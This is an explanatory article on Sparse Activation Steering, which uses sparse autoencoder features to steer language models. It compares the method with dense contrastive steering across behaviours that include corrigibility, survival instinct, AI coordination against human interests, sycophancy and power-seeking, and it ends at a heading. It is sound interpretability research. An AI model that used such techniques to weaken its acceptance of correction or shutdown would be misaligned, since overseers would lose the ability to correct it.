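# Sparse Activation Steering: controlling language model behaviour through sparse autoencoder features

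## Why steer a model through sparse features?

Sparse Activation Steering (SAS) changes how a large language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. It works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes between its input and its next word. A second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each list as a combination of many separate features. SAS then strengthens or weakens the features associated with a chosen behaviour, such as refusing requests or flattering the user. Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* and tested it on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

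A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. A token's activation at a given layer is the state of this vector at that point. Earlier layers pass information to later ones through the residual stream, so changing it can affect all the computation that follows.

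A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations during generation to make a behaviour more or less likely. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such vectors reliably change refusal, helpfulness and style.

### Contrastive activation addition

The standard method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), produces a dense steering vector, meaning one whose entries are nearly all non-zero. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues developed it on the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 (*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, 2023).

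CAA starts from multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. Take corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or change from humans. One question proposes that the model speak "in more slang and less formal language" and asks whether it consents. Option (A) is "Yes, I consent to this change" and option (B) is "No, I don't consent to this change". CAA turns the question into two prompts:

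- The positive prompt contains the question and both options, followed by the answer "(A)".
- The negative prompt contains exactly the same text, followed by the answer "(B)".

The experimenter runs both prompts through the model, reads the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer, and subtracts the negative prompt's activation from the positive prompt's. The answer letter is a sensible place to read the activation because, when Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue writing after it, the model typically justified whichever answer the prompt had given.

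Subtraction cancels much of what the two prompts share. It does not cancel the difference between the letters "A" and "B" themselves, which shows up clearly in the activations. The remedy is to vary which letter marks the behaviour and to average over hundreds of pairs. For a dataset D of questions p with positive answers c⁺ and negative answers c⁻, the vector at layer L is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\left[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\right]$$

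where a_L is the activation at the answer letter. During generation, CAA replaces the activation a with a + λv at every token after the user's prompt. The number λ is the steering strength, and a negative λ pushes against the behaviour.

Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviours and held out 50 questions on each for testing. Most of the questions came from Anthropic's published evaluation sets. GPT-4 wrote those for hallucination and refusal.

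| Behaviour | What the questions probe | Pairs used to build the vector |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | Siding with other AI systems, even over human interests | 360 |
| Corrigibility | Accepting correction or change by humans | 290 |
| Hallucination | Inventing facts or going along with false premises | 1,000 |
| Myopic reward | Preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later | 950 |
| Survival instinct | Reacting to the prospect of shutdown or alteration | 903 |
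| Sycophancy | Agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy | 1,000 |
| Refusal | Declining to answer a request | 408 |

The steering vectors worked better for some behaviours than others. In the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a steering strength of λ = 1 and 0.45 at λ = −1. Sycophancy barely changed on the same kind of test, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added. Larger strengths reduced the quality of the text, which limits how strongly the model can be steered.

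### Superposition and side effects

Nothing in this method confines the effect to the target behaviour. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five dense steering methods, including CAA, to steer three open models towards one goal at a time, then measured the effect on other behaviours too. Reasoning changed by less than 2%, while social behaviours such as sycophancy suffered most, with drops of up to 76%. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAA improved accuracy by roughly half on a test for claims with no support in the prompt or the training data, but it made the model worse at staying consistent with the text it was given.

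A popular explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. An activation space with n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents each concept as a direction and stores more than n concepts, some of those directions must overlap.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and spread them out like the points of a pentagon. The overlap caused little interference because rare features are seldom active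 at the same time.

The pentagon also shows why overlap matters for steering. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so moving an activation one unit along one direction also moves it about 0.31 units along each neighbour and −0.81 along each of the other two. Overlaps can be much smaller in a real model, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, but there are also far more concepts to disturb. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty with targeted edits in general, where changing an activation along one direction also changes its component along every overlapping direction.

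Bayat and colleagues give superposition as the reason why dense steering lacks precision. Siu and colleagues more cautiously call it a candidate hypothesis, because confirming it would mean isolating the overlapping concepts behind a given side effect and showing that the steering vector acts on them. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the vector contains things other than the target behaviour. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give an example of how this could happen. The questions used to build a corrigibility vector all concern changes to a language model, so the vector may also pick up something about computing.

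### Sparse autoencoders

On either account it would help to see what a steering vector is made of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for taking activations apart. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x with n entries into a much longer vector f(x) with M entries, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

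Each entry of f(x) is a latent, also called a feature, and M is the width of the SAE. Each latent's column in the matrix W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and the latent's value sets how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are biases learned in training. The function σ keeps latents from going negative and sets most of them to zero. One common choice, JumpReLU, leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero.

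Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second counts the non-zero latents, and β sets the penalty for each one. Limiting the SAE to few latents per activation is meant to make them monosemantic, so that each responds to a single concept. Many latents do seem monosemantic to human readers, but neither term measures interpretability, so it has to be checked after training.

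An SAE's decoder directions still overlap. There are M of them in the model's n-dimensional activation space, and because M is much larger than n, they cannot all be perpendicular. Working with latents lets an experimenter choose which directions to push and leave out irrelevant ones, but the chosen directions can still interfere with others once the decoder converts the latents back into an ordinary activation.

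Training SAEs on every layer of a modern model takes a lot of computing power, so the practical option for most researchers is to use a public collection. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released one for Gemma 2, called *Gemma Scope*, using more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. The main release has over 400 JumpReLU SAEs, which cover every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion one, at widths from about 16,000 to about a million latents. Most were trained on activations from the base models, which have not been trained to act as chat assistants. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

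Reconstruction is never perfect, and errors do more harm in the residual stream, where CAA vectors act. Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions and found that this consistently worsened the model's text prediction more in the residual stream than at the other two sites they tested inside each layer. They think this is likely because any single component contributes only a small part of the stream, whereas an error in the stream itself passes straight to all later layers.

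### Why not encode a finished vector?

The obvious way to steer with an SAE is to split an existing dense steering vector into latents, keep the relevant ones and discard the rest. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried variations on this in early 2024 with GPT-2 XL, an older and weaker model. Conmy and Nanda (2024) reported one clear success and one unclear result in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*.

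The successful case was steering towards anger. The original dense vector was the activation on the word "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm". Conmy and Nanda ran the "Anger" prompt through an SAE, found that the most active latent clearly tracked anger, and steered with that latent's direction alone. This gave a better trade-off than the full dense vector between producing angry completions and damaging the model's general text prediction. They measured anger only roughly, by counting completions that contained words from a list.

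The method worked less well for weddings, where the dense vector came from the sentence "I talk about weddings constantly" minus its negation. A vector made only from hand-picked, sensible-looking latents steered much worse than the original. Conmy and Nanda also built a vector from the latents that fired most strongly on the positive sentence. It improved drastically when they added a few latents that fired only on the negated sentence, and they were not sure why. They had more success editing the original dense vector, which steered better after they removed the directions of two latents that responded only to the spaces used to pad the prompts to equal length.

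Mayne and colleagues then showed that a finished steering vector is unsuitable as input to an SAE. They built CAA vectors for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B at layer 14, fed them to a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, and found two problems.

One reason an SAE can mislead when used to interpret steering vectors is that these vectors do not resemble the activations it learned to encode. They are far shorter, so the term W_enc v is small and the encoder's bias b_enc dominates the result. Mayne and colleagues demonstrated this by encoding a vector of zeros, which contains no information. The most active latents were 4888, at 89.06, and 15603, at 35.94. For the corrigibility vector, the same two latents came first, at 95.04 and 36.34. They also ranked highest for each of the other six CAA behaviours, so the top latents reflected the encoder's bias rather than the behaviour being steered.

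Scaling the vector up to a normal length does not fix this. Ordinary activations share a background component whatever the text. This background is strongly negative along the direction of latent 4888, and the encoder offsets it with a large positive bias. CAA's subtraction removes the background and scaling cannot restore it, so the bias has nothing to offset.

The other, more basic problem is that an encoder cannot output negative numbers, but a steering vector is a difference, so it should contain less of some concepts as well as more of others. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the latents that fired on either positive or negative corrigibility prompts fired more strongly on the negative ones. For each of the seven behaviours, of the 100 latents that differed most between the two kinds of prompt, 44 to 58 fired more strongly on the negative ones. Encoding the finished vector sets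 such latents to zero, as if they were irrelevant.

It can also produce false positives. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts, so the steering vector points away from its direction. That direction is nearly opposite to latent 3517's (cosine similarity −0.82), so the steering vector points towards latent 3517's direction. The encoder therefore activated latent 3517, even though it rarely fired on either kind of prompt. This may partly explain the wedding result, where latents from the negated sentence mattered so much.

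Mayne and colleagues proposed avoiding both problems by encoding each activation separately and then subtracting, which gives f(a⁺) − f(a⁻) instead of f(a⁺ − a⁻). Both inputs are then ordinary activations of the kind the SAE was built for. If a latent fires on both prompts, its bias appears in both terms and cancels. If it fires only on the negative prompt, it correctly gets a negative value. However, each pair now needs two encodings, and SAE errors can enter through both.

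Conmy and Nanda had already tried a version of this on their wedding prompts. They decoded both SAE encodings, then subtracted one result from the other. The resulting vector steered notably worse than the dense one at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high strengths. They tested only one pair of sentences, with an SAE they did not consider particularly good. SAS applies the same idea to sets of contrastive prompts, and it uses the differences between latents to build a new steering vector rather than explain an existing one.

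## How is a sparse steering vector built, applied and combined?

SAS starts from the same positive and negative completions as CAA, but encodes each completion's activation with an SAE before comparing the two sets. Each completion then has its own list of latent values, nearly all of them zero.

### Building the vector

For each latent i, let r⁺ᵢ be the share of positive completions on which it fires and m⁺ᵢ its average value on that side. Let r⁻ᵢ and m⁻ᵢ be the same quantities for the negative completions. The construction then runs as follows:

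1. Apply the threshold τ to each side. The vector v⁺ has the entry m⁺ᵢ wherever r⁺ᵢ is at least τ, and zero elsewhere. The vector v⁻ follows the same rule with r⁻ᵢ and m⁻ᵢ.
2. Find the latents with non-zero entries in both v⁺ and v⁻, and set those entries to zero.
3. Subtract, which gives the SAS vector v = v⁺ − v⁻.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SAS in *Steering Geometry* to compare it with six other steering methods. In their version, τ is a threshold on how often a latent fires. By the final subtraction, no latent has an entry on both the positive and negative sides, so this step only puts a minus sign on the latents from the negative side.

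The average could run over all completions on a side or only over those on which the latent fired. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) describes SAS as averaging encoded activations in the style of CAA, which suggests all completions. The choice makes little difference at a high threshold, because the average over all completions equals the average over the firing ones multiplied by the firing rate. At τ = 0.7, the average over all completions is at most 30% lower for any latent that passes the threshold.

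A toy SAE with four latents shows how the rules work:

| Latent | Positive completions | Negative completions | Entry in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean 2 | Does not fire | 2 |
| 2 | Mean 3 | Mean 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Fires too rarely to pass τ | Does not fire | 0 |
| 4 | Does not fire | Mean 1.5 | −1.5 |

The threshold removes latents like number 3, which reflect the content of a few questions rather than the behaviour. For example, a latent for slang might fire strongly on the corrigibility question about slang but would fire on few of the others.

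The threshold also helps remove latents that respond to the answer letters. If "(A)" marks the behaviour in half the questions, a latent for the letter A fires on about half the completions on each side. Any τ clearly above 0.5 removes this latent, and at a lower τ the next step removes it because both sides share it.

### What happens to shared latents

Latent 2 fires three times as strongly on positive completions as on negative ones, but SAS discards it. Simply subtracting the averages would give it an entry of 2, as large as latent 1's.

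The case for discarding shared latents is that many of them reflect what the two completions have in common, such as the question's topic or the multiple-choice format. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which applies a related method to models that control robots, justifies a similar filter by arguing that features firing similarly in both classes carry no contrastive signal. A latent with means of 3 and 3 fits that description, but subtraction would already cancel it. Latent 2 does carry a contrastive signal. If a model represents a behaviour partly by how strongly a latent fires, rather than by whether it fires, SAS loses that part.

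SAS applies the threshold before it removes shared latents, so raising τ can add a latent to the vector. For example, a latent might fire on 90% of positive completions and 60% of negative ones. At τ = 0.5 it passes the threshold for both sets, so SAS discards it as shared. At τ = 0.7 it passes only for the positive set and enters v with its full positive average, with nothing subtracted for the negative completions. At τ = 0.95 it passes for neither set and is excluded again. A higher threshold usually gives a sparser vector, but its latents are not always a subset of those selected at a lower threshold.

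The meaning of the negative entries depends on the data. Abootorabi and colleagues built vectors for 20 human values, such as achievement and tradition, and paired each answer expressing a value with one meant to be neutral about it, so a negative λ pushes towards neutrality rather than the opposite value. For most pairs, a language model wrote the neutral answer using one of six strategies, including objections about cost and warnings about side effects. A latent tied to only one strategy would probably fail a high τ, but a latent for raising objections in general could pass and enter v⁻.

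### Applying the vector

To steer a token, SAS encodes its activation a, adds λv to the latents, sets any negative results to zero and decodes. It then adds back the part of a that the SAE failed to reconstruct. With Enc for the encoder and Dec for the decoder, the rule is

$$a' = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{Enc}(a)+\lambda v)\big) + \big(a-\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(a))\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Bounhar and colleagues, who train their sparse vectors instead of averaging, also use ReLU to keep the latents non-negative, and they credit Bayat and colleagues for this use.

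The last bracket is the residual correction. At λ = 0 the two decoded terms cancel and a' equals a, so the model's behaviour is unchanged. Without the correction, the model would run on the SAE's reconstruction even at λ = 0, and its text would get worse for reasons unrelated to steering. The correction copies the reconstruction error through unchanged, so SAS cannot alter any part of a behaviour that the SAE's latents fail to capture.

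λ scales the averages in v, so at λ = 1, SAS raises each positive-side latent by the average amount at which it fired on the positive completions. It adds this amount even if the latent is already active, so latent 1 would go from 2 to 4. Clamping, the approach in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), instead sets a chosen latent to a fixed value, so clamping latent 1 at 2 would change nothing if it was already at 2.

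The same λ can still push one behaviour more strongly than another, because the length of v depends on how many latents pass the filters. *COAST* scales each decoded vector to length one to prevent this. Abootorabi and colleagues do the same with their CAA vectors, and accuracy peaked at strengths of about 15 to 20. Those values can't guide the choice of λ for a vector that keeps its original length.

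The experimenter also has to choose a layer, and SAS can use only layers for which someone has trained an SAE. Bounhar and colleagues copied activations from prompts that named the user's country into the model's run on versions that left it out, one layer at a time. They chose the layer where this did most to produce the culturally specific answer, which was layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 28 in Gemma 2 9B. Abootorabi and colleagues instead picked the layer where positive and negative activations were furthest apart.

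### When the edit is a fixed dense vector

Write z for Enc(a), the latents before steering. Subtracting a from both sides of the rule leaves a difference between two decoded vectors, which simplifies because the decoder is linear apart from its bias:

$$a' - a = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z+\lambda v)\big) - \mathrm{Dec}(z) = W_{dec}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(z+\lambda v) - z\big]$$

The bias appears in both terms and cancels. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) relies on the same cancellation in a method for vision models. The method amplifies the active latents, decodes them and subtracts the unamplified reconstruction.

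If no entry of z + λv is negative, ReLU does nothing and the change is

$$a' - a = \lambda\, W_{dec}\,v$$

This is a fixed vector in the model's ordinary activation space, the same for every input, and its entries are generally non-zero. In this case SAS and CAA both add a dense steering vector at run time and differ only in how they build it. *COAST* always works this way, decoding a filtered difference of latent averages once and then adding the resulting vector to the residual stream.

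The recipes are closely related too. Each activation is its reconstruction plus an error e. Taking averages over the positive and negative completions and subtracting gives

$$v_{CAA} = W_{dec}\,(m^+ - m^-) + (\bar e^{\,+} - \bar e^{\,-})$$

where ē⁺ and ē⁻ are the average errors on the two sides. If SAS kept every latent, its decoded vector would be the CAA vector minus the difference in average reconstruction error. Conmy and Nanda's attempt with the wedding prompts was this unfiltered version for a single pair. Whatever SAS gains or loses relative to CAA must therefore come from the missing error term, the two filters or the clipping at zero.

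Clipping makes the change depend on the input. For each latent, the change is

$$\delta_i = \max(\lambda v_i,\; -z_i)$$

A latent can always go up by the full amount, but it can go down only as far as zero. Take the toy vector v = (2, 0, 0, −1.5) and a token whose latents are (0, 3, 0, 0.5):

| λ | Latents before clipping | Latents after clipping | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3, 0, −1) | (2, 3, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, −0.5) |
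| 2 | (4, 3, 0, −2.5) | (4, 3, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, −0.5) |
| −1 | (−2, 3, 0, 2) | (0, 3, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 1.5) |

Unlike with a dense vector, reversing the sign of λ does not produce the opposite edit. At λ = 1 the main change is to latent 1, but at λ = −1 latent 1 does not change because it was already at zero. Doubling λ doubles the increase in latent 1 but removes nothing more from latent 4, so it changes the direction of the edit as well as its size, whereas with a dense vector it would change only the size.

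Clipping should also be common, since most latents are zero on any given token. When none of the latents to be suppressed is active, a positive λ adds λW_dec v⁺ and a negative λ adds |λ|W_dec v⁻. These dense vectors are built from different latents. Encouraging a behaviour and discouraging it are then nearly separate interventions, so evidence that one works does not establish that the other does.

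Abootorabi and colleagues replace ReLU with TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This adds another way for the edit to depend on the input. For example, with k = 2 and latents of (0, 3, 1, 0), adding v gives (2, 3, 1, −1.5), which TopK changes to (2, 3, 0, 0). The third latent drops from 1 to 0 even though its entry in v is zero.

### Combining behaviours

To steer several behaviours at once, an experimenter can add the behaviours' SAS vectors in latent space, each scaled by its own strength, and apply the steering rule once. Bayat and colleagues list easier composition as one of the interpretability advantages of sparse vectors.

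Sparse vectors help when combining two behaviours because each vector comes with a list of latents, which an experimenter can check for conflicts first. Addition itself is no advantage, since two CAA vectors can also be added, and their joint change to an activation is always exactly the sum of their separate changes.

If two SAS vectors have no latents in common, their changes also add exactly, even with clipping, because each latent receives a push from only one of them. Shared latents break this rule. Suppose that a second behaviour has the vector w = (0, 0, 1, 1.5), and apply both vectors at λ = 1 to the same token as before, with latents (0, 3, 0, 0.5):

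- The vector v alone changes the latents by (2, 0, 0, −0.5).
- The vector w alone changes them by (0, 0, 1, 1.5).
- The separate changes add up to (2, 0, 1, 1).
- The combined vector v + w = (2, 0, 1, 0) changes them by (2, 0, 1, 0).

The vectors for the two behaviours change latent 4 in opposite directions, and these changes cancel in the combined vector. When the vectors are applied separately, clipping limits v's reduction to 0.5 but leaves w's increase intact, so the totals differ. If the experimenter clips after each addition, the order also matters. Adding v first takes latent 4 from 0.5 to 0 and then to 1.5, whereas adding w first takes it to 2 and then to 0.5.

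Even vectors with no latents in common can interfere, because decoder directions overlap. The nearly opposite pair that Mayne and colleagues found, with a cosine similarity of −0.82, is an extreme example. Suppose one behaviour strengthens latent 14004 by one unit, another strengthens latent 3517 by one unit, and both decoder directions have length one. Their sum has length 0.6, compared with 1.41 if they were perpendicular, and it moves the activation only 0.18 units along each direction. Comparing the two lists of latents would not reveal this conflict, so the experimenter would also have to compare the decoded vectors.

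Abootorabi and colleagues made such a comparison for their 20 values. They used Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Some of their methods have no single steering vector, so they averaged each method's change to the activations over a set of prompts. For SAS, this average hides how the effect of clipping varies between inputs.

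Vectors for compatible values tended to point in similar directions, and vectors for conflicting values tended to point in different ones, with both sparse (SAS) and dense (CAA) steering. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, the similarities between SAS vectors had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the theory's predictions, compared with 0.46 for CAA. In Llama 3.1-8B, the correlations were 0.42 for SAS and 0.50 for CAA. Combining two compatible values should therefore push the model further towards what they share, while combining two conflicting values should partly cancel both.

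Some of this overlap may come from the data rather than the model. Many of the arguments used to build the vectors were labelled with several values, so different vectors could draw on arguments with the same mix of values. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation for SAS in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for the model's unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of sample may account for part of the drop. Even so, there is reason to build sparse vectors from examples that each show one behaviour if the vectors will be combined.

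## Does it steer as well as dense vectors?

Bayat and colleagues, who developed SAS, made a stronger claim for it at first than they did later. In February 2025, they reported that sparse vectors gave "finer-grained control" of Gemma 2 models. Later that year, they dropped that phrase in the version for COLM, a conference on language models, and described SAS as steering "on par with its dense counterpart", with advantages in interpretability.

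The later claim is easier to test. If SAS is on par with CAA, it should shift a behaviour about as much while doing no more damage to the model's other output. Two other groups have since compared SAS with CAA, each using both as baselines for its own new method. SAS did clearly worse than CAA in one comparison and about as well in the other.

### Six behaviours on Gemma 2 9B

In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) tested six of the seven CAA behaviours, leaving out refusal. They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 22 and used 50 held-out multiple-choice questions per behaviour. For each method they tried strengths of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and kept the best result in each direction. The table gives the average probability of the target answer.

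| Behaviour | Unsteered | CAA, pushing up | SAS, pushing up | CAA, pushing down | SAS, pushing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Corrigibility | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Hallucination | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Myopic reward | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Survival instinct | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Sycophancy | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

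CAA did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and SAS won the other by 0.01. On average, CAA raised the probability of the target answer from 0.37 to 0.62, while SAS raised it only to 0.43. For survival instinct, SAS had no visible effect in either direction. (The target answer there seems to be the one that accepts shutdown, because the system prompt meant to encourage it tells the model that it is happy to be turned off.)

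SAS was also much weaker than CAA when a system prompt opposed the steering. Prompted to think about the long term, the unsteered model chose the short-term reward with probability 0.01. CAA raised this to 0.73 and SAS to 0.10. With the opposite prompt, the unsteered probability was 0.99. CAA lowered it to 0.44, but SAS only to 0.96.

The group's own method, HiDRA, gave the best result in 11 of the 12 comparisons without a system prompt. Like SAS, it steers in a larger space than the model's own. It multiplies the activation by a random matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, adds an average difference computed in that space and maps the result back. HiDRA has no trained, interpretable latents, so its results suggest that a larger space can help even without sparse features.

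### Was the range of strengths fair?

The same λ can push harder in one method than in the other. CAA uses the whole average difference, whereas SAS discards shared latents and others that fail its filters, which could leave a much shorter vector. If the decoded SAS vector were a tenth as long as the CAA vector, SAS at λ = 2 would push only about as hard as CAA at λ = 0.2.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used a strength of 2 for a dense vector and 200 for the direction of a single SAE latent. The difference in strength should be smaller for SAS, because its vectors already contain the latents' average values, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

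A short vector could explain some of the SAS results better than others. For corrigibility, myopic reward and sycophancy, SAS raised and lowered the probability as intended, so a larger λ might well have closed part of the gap. For hallucination, however, the probability fell slightly even when SAS was meant to raise it, and for AI coordination it rose slightly even when SAS was meant to lower it. A larger λ is unlikely to help if the vector does not point towards the behaviour.

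A fairer test would raise each method's strength until the text began to deteriorate, then compare the effects at equal levels of deterioration. Pham and colleagues measured only answer probabilities in this comparison, and they varied λ but not τ. Their results are good evidence that SAS is weaker than CAA at the usual CAA strengths, but they do not show how strongly SAS can steer.

### Running time

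SAS was also slower. Pham and colleagues' steering runs on one H100 graphics processor took 37.98 seconds with CAA and 88.63 seconds with SAS, 2.33 times as long. The SAE had about 131,000 latents, and SAS as usually written computes all of them for every token it steers.

Much of this cost looks avoidable. With a JumpReLU SAE, the steering rule changes only the latents that have a non-zero entry in the SAS vector, so it reduces to

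$$a' = a + \sum_{i:\,v_i \neq 0} \max(\lambda v_i,\,-z_i)\,d_i$$

where zᵢ is the latent's value before steering and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Each zᵢ depends on a single row of the encoder. If 200 latents pass the filters, the program needs at most 200 of these values instead of 131,000. It can even skip the latents that λ pushes up, because clipping never affects them. This shortcut would not work with TopK, where the latents compete with one another.

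### Averaged and learned vectors

Bounhar and colleagues were more interested in whether it is better to calculate a steering vector by averaging or to learn it through training. They compared four methods:

| | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | CAA | SAS |
| Learned | BiPO | YaPO |

BiPO was an existing method and YaPO was their own. Both start from prompts x that each have a preferred answer y_w and a dispreferred answer y_l. For an answer y, define

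$$r_d(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x,\ \text{steered by } d\,v)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability the model gives the answer and d is either 1 or −1. This measures how much steering raises the answer's probability. Training adjusts v, and nothing else, to maximise the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(d\,\beta\,[\,r_d(y_w) - r_d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. With d = 1, the vector has to favour the preferred answer, and with d = −1 the same vector with its sign reversed has to favour the other one. YaPO applies v to the latents of an SAE, using the same steering rule as SAS, while BiPO adds v directly to the activation.

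The test questions were about everyday life in 15 countries and regions, including meals, greetings and weddings. Each question had a different answer for each country that shared the language, so a model had to tell Brazilian habits from Portuguese ones, for example. Half of the questions named the country, and half left the model to infer it from dialect and context. The table gives the accuracy of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of both kinds. The sparse methods used an SAE with about 65,000 latents.

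| Language | Unsteered | CAA | SAS | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.7% | 46.1% | 46.2% | 39.0% | 50.4% |
| Spanish | 24.8% | 38.2% | 38.6% | 29.2% | 39.3% |
| Portuguese | 24.1% | 41.0% | 39.4% | 28.9% | 41.7% |
| Arabic | 19.3% | 20.0% | 22.7% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Hindi | 31.0% | 50.2% | 41.6% | 32.3% | 56.8% |

On average, SAS is close to CAA or slightly ahead in every language except Hindi, but results vary widely between countries. SAS beat CAA in 9 of the 15 countries and regions, including Portugal (52.2% against 44.1%) and Mozambique (46.0% against 36.9%). But as with survival instinct, SAS sometimes does almost nothing where CAA has a large effect. In Brazil it scored 19.9%, the same as the unsteered model, while CAA reached 42.0%. In Nepal, which accounts for the whole gap in Hindi, SAS raised accuracy from 41.6% to only 44.9%, while CAA raised it to 64.9%.

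The lead in Arabic is less secure than it looks because it depends heavily on Morocco. SAS scored 19.5% there on the mixed questions, but 8.7% on those that named the country and 11.0% on those that did not.

Across the five languages, sparse vectors had slightly lower mean accuracy than dense ones when both were computed as averages (37.7% versus 39.1%), but much higher accuracy when both were learned (42.6% versus 30.4%). This suggests that SAE latents are useful for steering, but that the SAS recipe does not make the best use of them. Part of the gap between the learned vectors may come from the dense ones training slowly. In the runs Bounhar and colleagues plotted, the loss for YaPO, the sparse method, fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while the loss for BiPO, the dense method, was still above 0.3 after 600.

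### Longer answers and side effects

The ranking changed when the model wrote its own answers. Another language model scored each answer out of 10, giving up to 2 points for language, 3 for factual accuracy, 3 for cultural fit and 2 for content.

| Language | Unsteered | CAA | SAS | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.55 | 3.63 | 6.57 | 6.89 | 6.39 |
| Spanish | 5.57 | 2.64 | 5.62 | 5.89 | 5.85 |
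| Portuguese | 5.49 | 2.60 | 5.45 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic | 3.00 | 2.10 | 2.93 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Hindi | 4.24 | 2.25 | 4.48 | 4.46 | 5.21 |

CAA seriously damaged the scores, while SAS left them mostly unchanged. Bounhar and colleagues suggest that a single dense direction is too coarse for long answers. The steering strength must also matter. A weak enough CAA vector would have done less harm, though it might also have helped less on the multiple-choice questions.

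The best result for SAS came from the larger Gemma 2 9B, which Bounhar and colleagues tested only in Arabic. On the written answers, SAS raised the average score from 5.22 to 5.94, ahead of YaPO at 5.67, BiPO at 5.60 and CAA at 3.76. It came first in all four Arabic-speaking countries and regions. The comparison with the learned methods, YaPO and BiPO, is not quite even, because the group lacked the computing power to tune λ and τ for them as it had for SAS. The group did try different strengths for CAA, so SAS's lead over CAA is more reliable. On the multiple-choice questions, SAS and CAA scored almost the same, at 25.4% and 24.9%.

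SAS needed careful tuning to perform this well. On the 9B model, both CAA and SAS could produce unstable text even at strengths (λ) of 1 or less, and the best compromise was usually around λ = 0.5, with τ = 0.7 for SAS. On the 2B model, multiple-choice accuracy with both methods often collapsed once λ went above about 0.5. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that SAS vectors are always too short, a possible explanation for the weak effects Pham and colleagues found at strengths up to 2. However, the two studies used different layers and data, both of which affect the vector's length.

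None of the four methods had much effect on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 2B model scored 57.58% without steering, and no method lowered that by as much as one point. Bounhar and colleagues used the vectors from the multiple-choice task for this check, so it would not have detected the harm that CAA did to longer answers.

Bounhar and colleagues also tested the methods on hallucination, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 4, with higher scores for more of the behaviour. On the 2B model, the average score was 1.65 without steering, 1.90 with CAA, 1.76 with YaPO, 1.68 with BiPO and 1.60 with SAS, the only method to score below the unsteered model. On the 9B model, CAA was slightly ahead and SAS usually came second. They present this as a check on whether cultural steering vectors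 are too specialised, so it is weak evidence about vectors built for these behaviours.

### Steering with single latents

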